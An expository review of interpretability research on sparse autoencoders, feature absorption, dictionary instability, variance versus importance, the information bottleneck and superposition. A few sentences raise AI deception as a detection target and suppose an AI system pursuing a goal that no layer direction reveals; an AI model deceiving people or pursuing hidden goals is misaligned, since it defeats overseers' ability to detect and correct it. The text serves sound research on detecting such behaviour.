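Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the largest human test of this idea in *Local vs distributed representations*. They recruited 560 people (481 according to a 2026 revision of the paper) for three experiments on ResNet50, an image classifier. In the 2024 version, 393 passed the practice and attention checks, and each completed 40 trials.

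In each trial, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit or direction in the network and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two further photographs belonged with the first nine. One group saw photographs chosen for single units, and the other saw photographs chosen for directions in the activation space of the same layers.

The researchers found these directions with nonnegative matrix factorisation rather than SAEs. This method approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers, one containing a dictionary of directions and the other their coefficients. It has no sparsity penalty, but forbidding negative numbers tends to make the coefficients sparse. For each of 80 units, the researchers applied the method to the whole layer's responses to the 300 photographs that activated the unit most. From each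 resulting dictionary, they picked the direction that was most often the strongest.

Participants were significantly more accurate with directions than with units in all three experiments, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers. If one set of photographs shows fish and the other shows dogs, people can choose correctly without working out which visual feature matters. To limit this shortcut, the second experiment matched the categories in the two sets as closely as possible. Accuracy for units in the deepest layers then dropped sharply. The overall advantage of directions persisted but did not grow by a statistically significant amount.

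Colin and colleagues also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how much the network's score for the image's class fell. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit in all but one group of layers. This is weaker evidence that the network relies on those particular directions, because removing a direction changes many units at once.

The selection method may also have favoured the directions. Each was the most prominent pattern among photographs that already had something in common, whereas the researchers didn't select the units for prominence. Colin and colleagues warn that the task measures whether a set of photographs looks coherent, which is not the same as understanding a feature. The study supports looking beyond single units, but it can't show that SAEs are the best way to do so.

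### Nested concepts and feature absorption

Sparse coding assumes that the causes of an input are independent, but many concepts are nested. Every poodle is a dog, so a feature for poodles is never present without the feature for dogs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. They show that a penalty on activity favours the wrong dictionary when features are nested in this way.

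Suppose the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. Their directions, p and c, are orthogonal unit vectors. The correct dictionary contains p and c, but a dictionary containing p and the merged vector (p + c)/√2 can also reconstruct every input perfectly.

| Input | Share of inputs | Coefficients, correct dictionary | Penalty | Coefficients, merged dictionary | Penalty |
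|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Averaged over all inputs, the penalty is 0.30 for the correct dictionary and 0.27 for the merged one. If the penalty counts active latents instead, the averages are 0.30 and 0.25. Training therefore favors the merged dictionary. The encoder can easily produce this code, because a latent with weights p − c outputs 1 for the parent alone and 0 when the child is also present.

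As a result, the latent that seems to detect dogs does not activate for poodles. Someone who looked just at the inputs that activate it would see only dogs and probably not notice the exception. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The 1996 algorithm has the same kind of penalty and would favour the same dictionary, so a better search for the coefficients would not solve the problem.

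Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features, two of which had the probabilities above. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one was the child of another, the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the other two features were unaffected.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion weights, using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE, a latent responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A different latent responded to "short" instead. Its dictionary vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

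To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they took out the part of that latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases in which the main latent did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took its place. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, for example, because the cases it misses may follow no obvious pattern.

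A sparse autoencoder can merge features into one latent even when they are independent. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, a blue square activates two. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one, so the larger dictionary gives a sparser code. Olshausen and Field's small dictionary had less room for such combinations.

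### Dictionaries that change with size, seed and sparsity

If SAEs found a network's true features, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the others unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE must have lacked the information they carried. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Other latents made the reconstruction worse when added because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, but they could replace one or more of its similar latents.

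Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as expected if the larger SAE had merged them. To break down such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first, which had 49,152 latents. The second SAE rebuilt each vector from an average of about four entries in its own dictionary. For example, it rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from entries that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

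The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, leaving much of their content outside this breakdown. Still, the results make it hard to argue that any one dictionary size is correct. The second SAE doesn't identify a correct size either, because its own size also had to be chosen.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 after comparing SAEs trained on the same activations. In one case, the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3, and only 30% of the features appeared regardless of the starting weights. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of coefficients were more consistent than TopK SAEs. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list this instability among the main problems with SAEs.

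Researchers also have to choose how many latents should be active, without knowing how many features an input contains. In the example with colours and shapes, TopK with k = 1 can't rebuild a blue square from separate latents for "blue" and "square", so training has to merge them into a single "blue square" latent. If k is too high, latents may be active when the features they seem to represent are absent.

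Chanin and colleagues saw both kinds of error in the first-letter task. When few latents were active, the latent for a letter responded mostly to words that began with that letter, but it missed many of them. When many were active, it missed fewer but also responded to words that began with other letters. The best balance was around 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

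Tolooshams and colleagues found a similar dependence in image data, where the shapes of the patterns that ordinary SAEs learned changed considerably with the number of active latents. These SAEs also switched from one set of latents to another as a digit moved, because each coefficient shows only how strongly a pattern is present, not where it is.

### When readable features mislead

Untrained networks are a useful control because their features can't result from learning. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A random layer still produces similar activations for similar inputs, so an SAE can find groups of related words in its activations. Random layers also pass on a power-law spectrum from their input. An interpretable latent may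 therefore reflect patterns in the text and reveal little about what the network has learned to do with it.

Interpretable latents can also be unreliable. Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with about a million latents. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a latent, asked it to write similar texts, and checked how often these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with high automated interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

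That is only about 6% of the interpretable latents, but the sample left out rare latents and those that did not respond consistently to shortened versions of their own examples. People who compared the texts confirmed that the failures were real. They judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Average reliability also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs Tian and colleagues tested. Absorption could explain some of this decline, because it also becomes more common in larger dictionaries.

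Vision researchers don't agree on how to measure the readability of latents. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted automated scoring to images. They divided each photograph into patches and had a model write a caption for each one. A language model then described a latent from the captions and predicted the latent's activity on patches of other images. They checked the method in a user study.

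They then compared this score with the usual measures of a vision SAE, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and how close to perpendicular its dictionary vectors are. The measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. A dictionary can therefore satisfy the assumptions of sparse coding without being easy for people to understand. The new score is also limited because it depends on the captions and the patch size.

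### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the features a network uses, they should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a property of a text from the network's activations. The usual baseline is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. In the first-letter task, no SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested had a latent that matched the probe. The comparison is demanding because SAEs are trained without labels.

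Other researchers have also used labels when testing SAEs. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE latents for tasks with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, where a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help most. These probes sometimes did better than standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs were not competitive.

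A researcher who searches thousands of latents for one that tracks a property will also find some that match by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical test to address this. The test gives each latent a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no information about the labels beyond what the real latents provide. It then trains a classifier on the latents and copies together. A latent passes if the classifier relies on it much more than on its copy.

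Enkhbayar applied the test to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for a small language model, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The threshold was meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%, and 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters represent noise or misleading correlations, but a latent for French text would fail a test about film reviews and could still represent a real feature. The threshold also relies on the latents roughly following a Gaussian distribution, which is doubtful because they are often exactly zero.

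### Replies and new designs

Many researchers who have documented these failures still consider SAEs useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a layer's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This weaker claim is compatible with dictionaries that differ between training runs. But accepting it means giving up the hope that sparsity alone would identify the true causes, the hope that made the analogy with sparse coding attractive.

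Some changes between dictionaries are harmless. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for words beginning with capital L and with lowercase l. Someone who wants to detect both can combine the latents. Absorption is worse because the missing cases are scattered among many specific latents, which are hard to find without labels.

Zhang and colleagues analyse such combinations mathematically. If a concept can correspond to several latents being active at once, 1,000 latents provide 500,500 descriptions that use one or two latents each. A group of ReLU latents can also separate some concepts that a single latent can't, but only if no input outside the concept lies within the concept's convex hull. Nested concepts can violate this condition, for instance if some dogs of other breeds lie among the poodles in activation space.

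Matryoshka SAEs change the SAE itself by learning dictionaries of several sizes at once, each contained in the next. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input as well as it can on its own. If it has a latent for dogs but none for poodles, the dog latent has to respond to poodles too, which counteracts absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest borrowing from hierarchical sparse coding, an older method that builds nesting into the penalty.

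Tolooshams and colleagues replace each coefficient with a map of where in the image a pattern appears. The SAE can then represent a moving digit with the same few latents, and the patterns it learns change much less when the researchers alter the number of active latents. Both designs add an assumption about the data that the 1996 model lacks, one about how concepts nest and the other about how patterns move. They should therefore work best where researchers already know something about the structure of the features they want to find.

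## What the coding view leaves out of a network's computation

The reconstruction error of an SAE measures how much of a layer's activity the dictionary misses, but not whether the network uses the missing part. Thinking of activations as a code can also lead researchers to assume that whatever varies most matters most, that a code that looks efficient must come from a pressure to be efficient, or that activations are messages made of separate features.

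### Variance and importance

Suppose a layer's activity varies along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The network answers "yes" if the value along the second direction is positive and "no" otherwise. The second direction accounts for only about 1% of the variance, but it alone determines the answer. Removing the first direction would therefore discard about 99% of the variance without changing any answers.

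If the next layer reads the two directions with weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of its input is 100w₁² + w₂². A direction's contribution depends on both its weight and its variance, but the covariance spectrum shows only the variance. The variance is also partly arbitrary. If the network multiplied its activity along the second direction by ten and divided w₂ by ten, it would compute the same thing, but that direction would now account for half of the total variance. Variance is a better guide to a direction's contribution in the brain, where noise can drown out a weak signal before other neurons respond to it.

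In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. Yet according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any trace of the hard one.

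Ignoring variance and weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this would mostly highlight noise, because all but two dimensions of this layer must be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. They also note that the easy features such analyses find do affect what the network does, so the risk is in treating these features as the whole explanation.

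Language models give a more extreme example. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance principal components of the activations in the middle of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
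| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Much of this variance has little to do with the content of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 lies along one direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions. They help the model create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of the input. Other researchers have found that removing the weights that produce massive activations can severely damage a model, so this direction matters to the computation even though it carries little information about the text.

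Massive activations can make an SAE look much better than it is. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They then removed that direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstructions afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Some of the instability of SAEs therefore comes from how they handle a single direction.

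Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, suggest that language models may place semantic content in low-variance directions. For 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, they averaged the difference in activations between paired words. In 17 models, the resulting directions lay disproportionately along low-variance axes. SAE latents and linear probe weights showed the same pattern in the models where they could be tested.

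Acharya and colleagues measured the variance of the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens, not the variance of its activations, and they acknowledge that activations might give a different picture. The division between meaning and grammar is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. High-variance directions carried more information about parts of speech in six of eight models, but the differences were at most about five percentage points, and grammatical concepts such as verb endings also lay in the low-variance directions. Changing activations along high-variance directions disrupted the text more in three of five models.

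*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) looks at activations and reports that the direction of a model's prediction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

### Does training discard information?

In Barlow's early account, a good sensory code loses as little information as possible. A network trained on a task might do better to discard whatever the task doesn't require. The information bottleneck, a theory developed by Naftali Tishby and colleagues, makes this precise. If X is the input, Y the correct label and T the activity of a layer, the best code minimises:

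I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The constant β sets how much input information is worth keeping for each bit about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks learn such codes in two phases. They trained small networks with tanh units to classify 4,096 binary patterns, and estimated each layer's information about the input and the label by sorting each unit's activations into 30 bins. The layers first gained information about the label, then slowly lost information about the input for most of training. The researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of training and thought it largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

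Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with tanh units but saw no compression in ReLU layers. They traced the difference to the binning used to estimate information. As a tanh unit's weights grow during training, its activations first spread over more bins and then pile up near −1 and 1. Almost all of them then fall in the two end bins, and the estimate drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit's activations have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out as the weights grow.

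Without bins or added noise, the information between a continuous input and a layer's activations is usually infinite. For the 4,096 equally likely patterns, it would stay at exactly 12 bits as long as no two patterns produced identical activations. The measured compression therefore depends on the bins or noise the researchers chose, which aren't part of the network. Saxe and colleagues also found that compression can occur without randomness in training, and that networks can generalise well without compressing.

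One of their tests was consistent with the basic idea of the bottleneck. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, but they did so while learning the relevant part, not in a separate later phase. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains compression geometrically, as inputs of the same class moving closer together in activation space. In networks with internal noise, this clustering makes the inputs harder to tell apart and so reduces the information the hidden layers carry about them.

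Networks whose units are either on or off avoid the problem of infinite information. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 such networks and measured only layers small enough for a reliable estimate, about ten units for 10,000 test images. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. One network for handwritten digits ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had nearly reduced its input to one pattern per digit. But networks that compressed more were not consistently more accurate on new images.

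Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found both phases in language models with 7 and 32 billion weights, but a model with 1 billion did not get closer to the theoretical limit in the second phase. Across 47 models, those with more information about the following text per unit of information about the preceding text tended to score higher on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52). The estimates use a smoother version of binning, so they still depend on the chosen precision, and they cover only a few tokens of context.

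The transformer architecture also gives reason to doubt that language models discard most of the information they don't need, because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that these residual connections hinder compression and that even late layers contain rich information. Together, these results support a modest version of the bottleneck idea, in which training often makes irrelevant differences harder to read from a layer but need not erase them, and a network can perform well without erasing them.

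### Other causes of efficient-looking codes

Even without any pressure for efficiency, a code can have the form that efficient coding predicts. The order of learning may produce that form, which is how Benjamin and colleagues explained networks' sensitivity to common features. The input may also produce it, since even random layers can pass on the input's power-law spectrum. The architecture may matter too, as the difference between tanh and ReLU units shows.

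These causes can also act together. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first, which narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, each of which spreads its variance over different directions. When they trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every combination of its four digits, the gap disappeared. Input and architecture matter too, since a linear probe could decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

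Each explanation calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the input | test an untrained copy, and retrain on whitened or rotated inputs |
| Architecture | keep the data and change the activation function or layout |
| Order of learning | teach the rare or difficult features first, or train for much longer |
| Pressure for efficiency | change the noise, the number of units or the price of activity, and keep the data and task the same |

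Only the last control tests for efficiency directly. If a limit on resources shapes the code, tightening that limit should change the code in the way the theory predicts, just as Atick's theory predicts how the retina's filters change in dim light. Researchers would still have to check that the tighter limit didn't simply slow learning down.

A defender of efficient coding can reply that the hypothesis is about what a code achieves, not how it arises. Evolution needs some mechanism to produce efficient codes in animals, and gradient descent could play that role in networks. This is a reasonable use of the theory, but it weakens its predictions. For example, if efficiency is a by-product of the order in which a network learns things, it may not last when training continues or the task changes.

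### Codes without readers

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argued in 2019 that coding is a misleading metaphor for what neurons do. Experimenters often vary one property of a stimulus, find that a neuron's firing rate changes with it, and conclude that the neuron encodes that property. But the relationship may hold only under the conditions of the experiment. For example, an experimenter who keeps brightness fixed can infer the wavelength of a light from a cone's response. The rest of the brain lacks the information that brightness is fixed, so it cannot make the same inference from that response alone, because a dim light of one wavelength and a bright light of another can produce the same response.

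Brette also argued that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its symbols stand for, whereas a brain has to work out what its signals mean from how they relate to one another and to the animal's actions. Finally, spikes cause other events in a system full of feedback, so a one-way chain from stimulus to message to reader describes them poorly.

The point about feedback applies less to a network that processes each input in a single pass, but the point about experimental conditions applies fully, because what a probe appears to detect depends on which texts researchers choose.

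The best reply is to require more than a correlation before calling an activation a representation. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic test, which requires that researchers can reliably decode the information from the activity and that changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. An activation that passes this test affects the network's behaviour, whether or not one calls it a message. But researchers usually choose which signals to test using methods that favour high variance, so they may never test a weak but important one. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour.

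In principle, a system can compute with information that nobody could easily read. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues use this as an extreme example of how much representation and computation can differ. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may offer a clue to why learned codes tend to be simpler.

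### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks represent some features as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a network represents is a direction with its own understandable meaning. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and researchers could check the list for anything dangerous.

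Critics object that some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter makes sense only to someone who knows the program. An SAE might find a direction for such a counter, but the texts that activate that direction might have nothing obvious in common. Knowing that a direction is active for Arabic text also leaves open whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet, its grammar or both.

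A network may also have knowledge that no feature represents. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a programmer says that someone else's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This could be a good description of how the program plays, even if none of its rules say so and the habit results from many other rules interacting. An AI system could likewise pursue a goal that does not appear as a direction in any layer.

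These objections do not apply to the weaker claim that some important features are directions, and many uses of SAEs require only that claim. Someone who finds a direction involved in deception has learned something useful, but failing to find one in a large dictionary is much weaker evidence that the model won't deceive anyone.

### When individual units matter

A biological neuron is a physical unit with its own threshold and energy use, so it makes sense to ask how many neurons are active. In some layers of an artificial network, however, the units are only one of many equally good sets of axes for describing the layer's activity.

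In a transformer, each token has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Suppose that one layer writes the vector h to the stream and the next reads it through a matrix W. If R is a rotation, the first layer could write Rh instead and the next could read through WRᵀ. The result would be the same, because:

WRᵀRh = Wh

If every layer that uses the stream makes the matching change, the whole network computes the same function (ignoring some details of how models rescale the stream). But each unit of the stream now responds to different things, and the number of units close to zero may have changed too.

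Rotating the axes changes what a ReLU layer computes. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Researchers say that a layer that depends on the axes in this way has a privileged basis. This can favor features that line up with single units, but it does not guarantee them.

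The residual stream has no privileged basis in theory, but training may still favour some of its units, since massive activations appear in only a few of them. Information theory cannot identify which axes matter, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of the code. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose the measure partly for this property, and concluded that interpreting a single neuron is practically meaningless. But the form of the code matters to the next layer, because one matrix multiplication can extract the information from some forms and not others.

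### Computing with overlapping features

The toy model of superposition stores features and reads them back out. Networks can also compute new features while the old ones share units. Suppose there are 12 inputs, each 0 or 1, in six pairs, and the network has to report for each pair whether both inputs are on. It has only four hidden units, which can form six different pairs. The network assigns each pair of inputs to a different pair of units, and each unit adds up all the inputs assigned to it:

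hidden unit = ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1)

output for a pair = ReLU(sum of its two hidden units − 1)

If both inputs of one pair are on, that pair's two hidden units output 1, the other two output 0, and only the correct output is active. If one input from each of two pairs is on, at most one hidden unit is active and every output is 0. Four units can therefore compute six functions without error when at most two inputs are on, but with three on, the network can produce false outputs.

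Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for this kind of arrangement in networks with one hidden layer trained on logical formulas such as "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄". Inputs that a formula combined had matching patterns of positive weights on the same groups of units far more often than expected by chance. For several small networks, the researchers could reconstruct the whole computation from the weights without looking at activations. As formulas grew, the groups no longer fitted into the available units and accuracy fell sharply.

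In these networks, features share units because the network has to combine them. A list of the hidden layer's features would not show which inputs each unit combines or what function it applies to them. The experiments show that gradient descent can find such solutions, but because they involve only small networks and simple logic, they don't show how common these solutions are in large models.

### Features on curves

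Some features form a curve instead of a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Each day has its own position on the circle. The researchers asked two models questions such as which day is two days after Monday. When they moved the activations to a different point on the circle, the models' answers shifted towards the day that matched the new position.

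With seven days evenly spaced around a circle, moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. This depends on the order of the days, whereas the features in the toy model's pentagon are unrelated and any of them could swap places. An SAE that gives each day its own latent could reconstruct the circle well, but the list of latents would not show that Monday is next to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues recovered this structure by grouping latents with similar dictionary vectors and examining each group as a whole.
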